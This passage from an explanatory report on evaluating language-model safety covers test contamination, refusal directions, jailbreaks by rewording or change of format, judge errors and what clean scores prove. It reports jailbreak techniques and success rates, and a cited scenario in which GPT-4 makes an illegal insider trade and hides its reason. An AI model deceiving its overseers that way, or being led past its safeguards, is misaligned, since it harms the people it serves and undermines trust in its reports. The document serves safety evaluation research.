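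The new prompts were also harder. Many of the public ones state a harmful purpose openly, whereas the new ones put it in a plausible professional setting. One new prompt asks what protects an organisation against social engineering (tricking staff into giving away access). A security manager could ask that in good faith, so a guard that allows it has arguably made no mistake. The annotators agreed closely on how to label the new prompts, but they could have agreed on too strict a standard.

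Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, because the guards did not do well on public prompts generally. As a group, they made errors on between 9% and 28% of JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category, but on 55% and 57% of the prompts in two public collections of jailbreaks. Contamination could still account for some of Qwen3Guard-8B's high score, but so could ordinary training on similar prompts, and Young says the study cannot prove contamination. The more likely explanation is a mixture of harder prompts and overfitting to the public style, where overfitting means learning features of the training examples that don't carry over to new cases. Young would have needed new prompts written in the old plain style to separate these two effects.

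*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap and attributes it to memorisation. A guard called protectai-v2 scored a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms. The two tests also differ in content, so the gap is only weak evidence of memorisation.

### How contamination can make behaviour worse

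Researchers often check for contamination by looking for test items in the training data. *HARC* (2026), for example, reports that one of its training sets overlapped with its tests in topic but not in exact prompts. A check for exact matches would miss paraphrases, discussions of the test and machine-written imitations, all of which *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts as contamination. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a 2024 experiment found that altered copies of test items could raise scores almost as much as clean examples from the same field. That work concerned benchmarks in general, where contamination usually raises the score.

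A safety score might instead fall. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) studied a prompt, published in November 2023, that gives an assistant the chance to trade illegally on inside information. They used 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model received each prompt 100 times, and the violation rate was the share of runs in which it made the illegal trade.

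Qwen 3 almost never violated the rule on much shorter or much longer variants, but did so about 31% of the time on the published prompt and at similar rates on variants of about the same length. Llama 3.3 had a violation rate near zero on much shorter variants, above 85% on the published prompt, and high but erratic on the remaining variants. A static test using only the published prompt would have overstated how often Qwen 3 violated the rule on many other versions of the request.

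Leaked safety tests may affect models differently from most other leaked tests because of the text that accompanies them. A leaked mathematics problem often comes with the correct answer, whereas the paper that introduced the trading scenario describes GPT-4 making the illegal trade and then hiding the reason for it. Because a model learns to predict what comes next in its training text, text like this could teach it to continue the scenario with a violation. If a developer instead trained the model on the same prompt followed by a refusal, its score on the test would probably rise. In the library's case, a public log of the assistant leaking loan records and a training file of polite refusals could have opposite effects even if they contained the same questions.

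Nobody has shown that this happened to Qwen 3 or Llama 3.3. A serious rival explanation, suggested by Aithos, the foundation behind the study, is that the published prompt's length, structure and framing may be unusually good at producing violations. In the longer account of the study, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, several older models also do worst at or near that prompt, including Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen it because its training data ended too early. Researchers tend to publish a scenario because models misbehave in it, so rewordings will often produce fewer violations, whether or not any model has read the original.

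The scenario is also very sensitive to wording in general. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) reports that surface changes alone raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%. A companion post, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, describes 36 versions that vary details such as names, punctuation and sentence structure. With swings this large, a peak at one published wording is only modest evidence that the wording was in the training data.

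### Evidence from inside models

Another way to compare the explanations is to look at what a model computes before it replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then take the difference:

$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

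Researchers call $\mathbf{r}$ a refusal direction because adding it to the representation of a request, at a suitable point in the model, makes a refusal more likely. If refusal relied on a separate mechanism for each language or format, a direction computed in one should have little effect in another.

A refusal direction found in English also has a large effect in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful test prompts into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

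Yet the models failed far more often in some languages than in others. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Memorised English sentences alone can't easily account for the good result in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. On a measure of this separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German. This can't fully explain the failures, because Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, despite its far higher failure rate.

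The three models whose internal representations Zhao and colleagues studied often detected harm without refusing. The representations grouped requests mainly by harmfulness at the end of the user's words, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the end of the template. At the earlier point, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were mostly grouped with the harmful requests it refused. Some jailbreaks likewise weakened the refusal signal without removing the harm signal. Such failures are consistent with both narrow coverage and surface cues, because either could leave a model able to detect harm but without a reliable link from detection to refusal.

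Work on pictures gives more support to the narrow-coverage explanation. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model locates something in a picture from a description. It places each request on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary harmless text and 1 is the average for AdvBench. In VisionReasoner-7B, harmful requests in this task averaged 0.08, so the model represented them almost like harmless text. After safety training that covered the task, they averaged 0.49, while the average for harmless requests rose only from 0.04 to 0.11. Qwen3-VL-8B changed in the same way, with its average for harmful requests rising from 0.23 to 0.56.

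Refusal in models that accept pictures also depends heavily on text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful text requests whether the picture was harmful, blank or missing. When a picture contained words, the models seemed to read and respond to them.

The refusal response that text triggers partly extends to pictures. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), refusal directions computed from text alone made models more likely to refuse harmful pictures, though applying them strongly also made models refuse safe ones. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a similar effect for risky combinations of picture and text that the models had failed to refuse. But *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time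 Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an average similarity of only 0.35 between a text refusal direction and the shift caused by adding an image, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement noise.

Overall, the internal evidence favours narrow coverage over contamination. These models have a way of refusing that works across languages and partly across media, but unfamiliar formats don't always trigger it.

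This evidence is weaker at ruling out surface cues, because the measurements may pick up those cues themselves. *False Sense of Security*, by a different team (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), studied probes, small classifiers meant to detect harmful requests from a model's internal representations. The probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction, and simple methods that count short runs of words did about as well. The same problem could affect the refusal directions, since both the language study and Zhao and colleagues drew harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from a general collection with a different style. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the representation along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction did not.

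The single-direction account is probably also too simple. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work that found several safety directions in one model, and other work in which adding a direction had unreliable effects on new inputs. Nearly all of this research uses small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial ones.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

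The guard-model study changed the novelty and style of its prompts together, and the published-prompt study had no control over the models' training data. A researcher could avoid both problems by training a model on an invented rule. The library's rule would work if nobody had published a test of it.

The researcher would write 400 plain English requests that break the rule and divide them at random into a leaked half and a held-back half, so that neither was harder. The researcher would also rewrite each held-back request without the usual words, and photograph a typed copy of the original. Another 200 requests would use the usual words harmlessly. Before the main test, the researcher would use permitted questions to check that the model could read the photographs.

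Several copies of one open model would then learn refusal from a separate set of plain English examples. One copy would see only these examples. Others would also see the leaked requests followed by refusals, the leaked requests followed by disclosures, or a separate set of photographed requests followed by refusals.

| Comparison | If coverage is too narrow | If the model relies on cue words | If contamination matters |
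|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked and held-back requests, in copies that saw the leaked half | No difference | No difference | More refusals of leaked requests after training on refusals, fewer after training on disclosures |
| Held-back requests with and without the usual words | Perhaps fewer refusals without them | Fewer refusals without them, and refusals of harmless requests that contain them | No difference |
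| Held-back requests as typed text and as photographs | Fewer refusals of photographs, until training includes them | No difference, because the words are the same | No difference |

Testing whether a model relies on familiar words requires harmless requests as well as reworded harmful ones. Removing familiar words also takes a request further from the training examples, so either change could explain a failure. The model would refuse a patron who wanted to reserve the same books as her neighbour only if it relied on cues in the wording.

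Two hundred requests in each condition would be about enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of 80%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences would require more requests. The result would apply most directly to the model and training method the researcher used.

A tester can't control a commercial model's training data, but can still compare the model's results on published items with its results on new ones written to match them in style and difficulty. Testing whether the model has memorised the published items would also help. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes one method, in which the tester gives a model the beginning of an item and measures how closely its continuation matches the real ending. GPT-4.1's continuations passed the threshold for memorisation on 3.5% of items from AgentDojo, a test of whether AI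 agents obey instructions hidden in their data. A low figure like this makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but the model could still have learned from paraphrases.

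## How many of these failures are produced by the rewriting or the grading?

Nobody has measured how many of these failures come from the rewriting or the grading, and the share probably differs a great deal between studies. Grading errors can explain most of a failure rate of a few per cent, but very little of a jump from 4% to more than 80%. Changes the rewriting made to the request are harder to rule out as a cause, because the studies with the largest jumps changed more than the format. The rates are also hard to interpret because a reply can be graded unsafe and still be useless, and testers often pick rewrites they expect to work.

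### Does the rewritten request still ask for the same thing?

A tester might turn "Which books does my neighbour have out?" into a request for a short story in which a librarian gossips about a neighbour's reading. An assistant that invents a title for the story has not revealed anyone's loans. If the tester counts the story as a failure, the score reflects the change to fiction, which altered the purpose of the request.

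Rewriting can remove the harm from a request, and a model that answers the rewritten version has then done nothing wrong. *HarmTransform* (2025) used language models to reword openly harmful requests in less obvious terms, and reports that some results had drifted so far that human annotators could not tell them from harmless text.

Galisai and colleagues state that their rewrites combine unfamiliar language with an analytical exercise, so the rewrites target both of the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues proposed. The rise in unsafe replies is the joint effect of the language and the exercise, but only the language is a change in format.

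*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite 1,200 AILuminate prompts as verse, with instructions not to enrich the harmful content. The researchers also checked that each prompt stayed in its original hazard category. These precautions help prevent a rewrite from asking for more than the original did, but very different requests can share a category. "Which books does my neighbour have out?" and "Why do libraries keep loan records private?" could both go under privacy, though only the first asks for private information.

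A clean control would need at least the harmful request and a harmless counterpart, each written in plain wording and in the new format. For the library, the counterpart could be a patron's question about her own loans. If the assistant answers both verse versions, the new format has stopped it from telling them apart. If it refuses both, it is probably refusing anything in verse. People who don't know the purpose of the test should also read all the versions and write down what each one asks for.

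If the new format also adds a task, the tester needs another version of each request that includes the task but keeps the plain wording. Suppose the assistant refuses 97% of plain requests, 75% of plain requests with the added task, and 60% of requests with both the task and the new style. The task then accounts for 22 points of the drop in refusals and the style for another 15.

Some studies use parts of this design. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts each harmful request and a harmless counterpart in the same position within the same frame, keeping the topic and the form of the reply constant. Nobody independently validated the counterparts. One turned out to be harmful, and another pair was malformed. Removing both pairs changed no reported effect by more than 0.81 percentage points, but that doesn't establish the quality of the remaining pairs.

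Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a neater control in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention alarming objects, then reworded them again to mention unicorns and magic potions. They kept an alarming problem only if the model solved the unicorn version. A correct answer to that version shows that the rewording preserved the problem and that odd vocabulary alone did not confuse the model. This control is harder to apply to harmful requests because they seldom have a single correct answer.

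Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning seems to have a modest effect on safety, at least on average. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that such rewording did not make the frontier models it covers systematically more likely to comply. The effect of each kind of rewording was small and mostly not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Where the effect was significant, the replies usually became safer.

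Some requests that a model handled safely in the standard wording still drew an unsafe reply in another wording, and a comparable share of harmless requests went from being answered to being refused. This looks more like general inconsistency than a weakness specific to safety, although the harmful and harmless requests were not matched. The effect remained but was smaller when grading was tied to human judgement and intent was controlled for.

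These results are hard to reconcile with the jumps of 70 to 85 points that Golchin and Wetter found, unless the two studies changed different things. They probably did, since Golchin and Wetter's rewriting sometimes changed the setting too. The objection is therefore a good reason not to attribute the largest gaps to format alone. It is a much weaker defence of the models, because a reply that contains what the original request was after is just as dangerous to the neighbour whether a new setting or a new style produced it.

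### How often do judges err?

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can flag a safe reply or miss an unsafe one. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of unsafe replies, TPR the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the attack success rate that a tester should expect to see:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

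Suppose the library assistant reveals a loan in 1% of its replies, and the judge flags 90% of these but also 5% of safe replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. The tester reports a failure rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged replies are false alarms. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.4%.

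Judge error of this size distorts bad scores far less than good ones. A true rate of 80% would appear as 73%, which is too low rather than too high. The judge would have had to flag about 87% of the safe replies to rewritten requests to explain Golchin and Wetter's entire jump on AdvBench.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closest to suggesting that a judge could be that bad on unusual text. It collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' replies to 100 HarmBench requests, sent either unaltered or with one of several attacks. It then compared four automated judges with the human labels on a subset containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

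Those figures describe difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would grade correctly. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. According to its counts, 78% of the labelled replies were harmless, but according to the percentages printed beside them, 78% were harmful. The counts seem more likely to be right, because the paper also reports fewer labels at higher harm ratings.

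The judges' errors depended on the combination of request and model, and did not simply increase as requests became stranger. Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests were among the hardest to grade, and HarmBench's own judge was right about them as little as 45% of the time. Its accuracy reached 58% on a larger Gemma model's replies to the same kind of request. A tester therefore cannot assume that grading is reliable for unaltered requests and unreliable only for rewritten ones.

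Adding more judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges had misgraded a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

Judges also differ greatly in strictness. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence had five models from different vendors regrade every reply that an initial scorer had flagged. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the replies as harmful, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Franco counted a failure only when at least four of the five agreed. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies met that standard, depending on the target model and the type of test.

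Some errors make a model look safer than it is. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models can pass a harmful reply because it opens like a refusal. This may be because their training data contains few such replies. One dataset the researchers audited had none, and in another they made up only 0.58% of the refusals. Franco read a random sample of replies that all five judges had called harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then usually supplied what the request sought.

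Two equally safe models can also get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, 50% of each model's replies are truly unsafe, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. For one model it catches 76% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones; for the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats using one set of error rates for several models as an assumption testers have to justify, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can lead them to pick the wrong winner in a close comparison.

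A tester who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which in the present terms is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the library this gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%, as it should. But the tester has to estimate the error rates from replies that people have also graded, and when failures are rare, a small error in those estimates can greatly change the corrected figure. If the tester estimated the false-positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be below zero. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-graded safe replies, and the tester may need a separate sample for each format and model.

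Human checks are the best evidence that the large gaps are not mainly due to grading errors. Golchin and Wetter's judge disagreed with human experts on only 10% of a sample of replies. If every disagreement were a false alarm and the sample were typical, the AdvBench rate after rewriting would still be about 78%. The style benchmark's 55% is less reliable because people checked only the uncertain cases and the automated graders were biased towards unsafe grades.

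### Unsafe grades for useless answers

Even a perfectly accurate judge may measure the model's willingness to comply rather than the harm its reply could do. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not the instructions it gave would work. This choice can make a very large difference, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they graded the same replies by several methods.

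Usefulness is hard to grade directly, since few people can tell whether dangerous instructions are correct. Nikolić and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. The loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{usual accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{usual accuracy}}$$

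where the second accuracy covers only the questions that the model did answer. A model that normally solves 90% of the problems and solves 45% after a jailbreak has a tax of 50%.

The tax reached 92% for one combination of jailbreak and mathematics problems but was close to zero for other jailbreaks. Two methods could therefore get past refusals equally often but produce answers of very different quality. An attack success rate that counts every non-refusal would be the same for both.

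Those models date from 2024, and newer ones lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Haiku often could not decode the disguised question. The most effective jailbreak in the study reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%.

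Across the models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.8% on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, accuracy fell by about 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training. Longer and more elaborate disguises also tended to reduce accuracy more.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so these figures describe what a persistent person could obtain. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, so the losses on open-ended work could be larger. Even so, the researchers, who work for Anthropic and might have welcomed a large jailbreak tax, conclude that developers should not count on such a tax in arguing that a model is safe. Useless answers may well have inflated the rates in older studies of weak models,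 but they are a poor explanation for failures in the strongest models of 2026.

Some harms don't depend on accuracy. A harassing letter can distress its recipient even if its facts are wrong, and a false claim about what the neighbour has borrowed could embarrass her as much as a true one.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, when an answer is useful but not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the unaltered requests. One request was for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the relevant OpenAI policy for one of the ten requests on political activity, might break it for seven and would not for two. A high compliance rate on such a list partly reflects the choice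 of requests.

### Rewrites chosen because they work

Researchers who study jailbreaks concentrate on the ones that succeed. Galisai and colleagues built their benchmark on two earlier projects that had already found stylistic rewriting effective. The resulting failure rate applies to requests in those styles and doesn't estimate how often the model fails when patrons write as they normally would.

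The size of the difference depends on how common the format is. The failure rate is 3.84% for the original wording and about 55% for the rewrites. In two hypothetical cases, the overall rate would be 3.9% if one harmful request in a thousand used the rewritten style, and about 9% if one in ten did.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

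Their main example is a published contest between two automated attacks, which scored 89% and 31%. The winner had 392 replies per request from which to pick the most harmful, whereas the loser had one. With that many tries, even a rare failure becomes nearly certain. If the library assistant reveals a loan 1% of the time, the chance of at least one disclosure in 392 independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

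Repeating a request can therefore succeed almost as often as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model from 2023 and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge.

Technical details can shift a rate too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on one model with several reasonable software settings and obtained success rates from 71% to 85%. They also note that researchers often test on 40 to 160 requests. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Differences of ten points between separate studies are therefore weak evidence about the models, but these causes alone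 can't explain the gaps of 50 points or more within a single study.

Selection doesn't undermine a claim that failures exist. If somebody claims that the library assistant protects loan records in every format, one disclosure in verse refutes the claim, however the tester came to choose verse. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of adversarial testing from their criticism. Selection is also appropriate when the test is about people who are trying to get past the safeguards, because they too will choose what works. It is a mistake, however, to apply the failure rate from such a test to everyone.

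### Unusual formats and new ones

Franco's study, first published in June 2026, is the main evidence against the idea that strange formats defeat current models. It found that well-known disguises almost never worked against Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, though testing that adapted to the model still found failures.

The result makes sense if a format causes failures because it is new to the model's training, rather than because people rarely use it. Hardly any library patron writes in Morse code, but an assistant trained on Morse examples may reliably refuse a harmful request written in it. Photographs of handwritten notes are ordinary, but they could be new to an assistant that learned to refuse only from typed text. Well-known disguises are rare in everyday use, but researchers have published them for years, so developers have had ample opportunity to train against them. The same may be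 true of translation. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* notes that models have improved at handling translated requests since the early studies.

This explanation is an inference, because Franco tested the models from outside and could not examine their training data. Adaptive testing also keeps whatever succeeds, so the failures it finds may involve formats the model has already seen. A tester who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar input should still choose formats the model is unlikely to have seen, rather than ones that merely look odd.

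## What can a clean score on a fixed test prove?

A clean score, meaning no failures, can show that a model seldom fails on requests like those in the test. If the test has 520 independent items, a clean score puts the failure rate on such requests below about 0.57%, or one in 174. This is strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. A clean score alone sets no limit on failures in formats the test leaves out, however long the test is.

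### The limit from zero failures

Suppose the library assistant passes all 200 of its tests. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because an assistant that reveals a loan once in a thousand requests will usually get through 200 without doing so. If the tests are independent and the failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

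$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the library's 200 tests, the limit is 1.5%. An assistant with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.5%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

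Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications in $n$ patients that the risk could still be as high as $3/n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, whose 520 requests give the limit of 0.57%. One failure would raise the limit to about 0.9%.

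The 1.5% figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the library expects 10,000 nosy requests a year, that rate would mean 150 disclosures, but the real number could easily be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits to be cautious may get misleading results when they base later decisions on them.

The limit on the failure rate for a whole list of prompts also doesn't apply to each subject on it. If a product passed all 12,000 prompts in AILuminate's official test, its limit would be 0.025%. Each hazard category has only 1,000 prompts, so the limit for any one category would be 0.3%. A model that refused all three of the chemical and biological requests left in the mixed-language study could still have a failure rate as high as 63% on such requests.

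The meaning of a clean score also depends on how well the judge detects unsafe replies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when a trial reports none. If a judge catches only 70% of unsafe replies, 520 clean grades are consistent with a true unsafe-reply rate of up to 0.82%.

A clean score is weaker evidence when a developer has tested several versions of a product, because each version had some chance of passing by luck. If the library's developer runs 20 versions of the assistant on the same 200 requests and releases one that passes them all, the usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which doubles the limit to 3%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this correction to choose among many decision rules for image classifiers. It needs 171 examples without an error to show that the error rate is below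 5%, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance. The formula doesn't apply if the developer also trained the assistant on the test requests, because those requests are no longer a fresh sample.

### How many independent tests is a list worth?

An assistant that refuses "Which books does my neighbour have out?" will almost certainly refuse "What books has my neighbour got out?" The second request adds very little information, but the formula gives it full weight. Golchin and Wetter found many such near-duplicates in AdvBench. If its 520 items provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit rises from 0.57% to about 3%, or one request in 34.

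The 100 is an illustration. To estimate the real figure, survey statisticians divide the number of items by a correction for grouping:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of items in a group of similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. If the correlation is 0, the items are effectively independent. If it is 1, the model passes or fails all the items in a group together, so each group counts as one item. With groups of about 22 items and a correlation of 0.2, 520 items would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

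Kaur cautions that putting this effective number into the zero-failure formula is a shortcut. A fuller model of the same groups, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 1.6%, which is well below 3% but nearly three times the figure for 520 independent items.

The correction can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.9 across 30 models, so about 40 questions gave as much information as one independent question, and the whole test was equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on a reading-comprehension test. Neither test measures safety, and a tester would have to measure the correlation separately for AdvBench and for each model.

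Engineers who certify safety-critical software have the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao studied how confident an assessor should be when successive tests may be related (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2023). In some of their scenarios, a run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few. One possible explanation is that a clean run may mean only that the tests were limited to inputs the software handles well, while a few scattered failures suggest that the tests covered a wider range.

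Asking for several replies to each request doesn't solve the problem, but it can reveal inconsistent refusals. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that a test with one reply per request can't distinguish such a model from one that always refuses. When Broadwater sent the same requests many times, models with similar scores on a short test had substantially different failure rates. Ten replies to each of the library's 200 requests would still cover only 200 requests, so the tester couldn't treat them as 2,000 independent tests.

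Developers' reports don't always separate the number of prompts that produced a bad response from the total number of bad responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 as an example. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received one.

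### How far should a clean score change somebody's mind?

A regulator who already has an opinion about a model may want to know how much a clean score should change it. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses: that the failure rate is $p$, and that it is half of $p$. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run under the first divided by the chance under the second:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

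The regulator multiplies her earlier odds on the higher rate by $\Lambda$ to get her new odds. If $p$ is 1%, each clean item multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so it takes 138 clean items to halve them. It takes 1,386 if $p$ is 0.1% and 13,862 if $p$ is 0.01%. The number needed is roughly $1.4/p$, so it grows tenfold when the harm is ten times rarer.

| Failure rate $p$ | Clean items needed to put the rate below $p$ with 95% confidence | To halve the odds of $p$ against $p/2$ | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
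|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. She should then want those odds to fall a hundredfold. A list of 915 items would be enough for a failure rate of 1%, but she would need more than 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

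For common harms, the argument supports using fixed lists. Suppose the regulator thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and the model passes 520 independent items. The probability she assigns to the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. Kaur argues on this basis that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. The result depends on the items being independent. If the 520 items provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, the probability falls only to 38%.

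The same clean score provides little evidence about rarer harms. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the score lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If the rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, the probability falls only to 49%.

Kaur also compares a clean score with a single failure, and the comparison is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model would fail about five times in 520 at a 1% failure rate and between two and three times at 0.5%. The two results favor different rates, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when $p$ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. One reproducible failure also refutes the claim that a model can't produce some output at all, which no number of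 clean items could prove.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more requests than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. A tester needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, AdvBench would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security company, and its mathematics is a simple extension of a standard result that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Anyone can check the formulas, so for them it matters little that the paper is a preprint. The harm rates are less certain because Kaur assumes them. Kaur claims that if a harm's rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean items can't halve the odds, but doesn't claim to know which kinds of harm are that rare.

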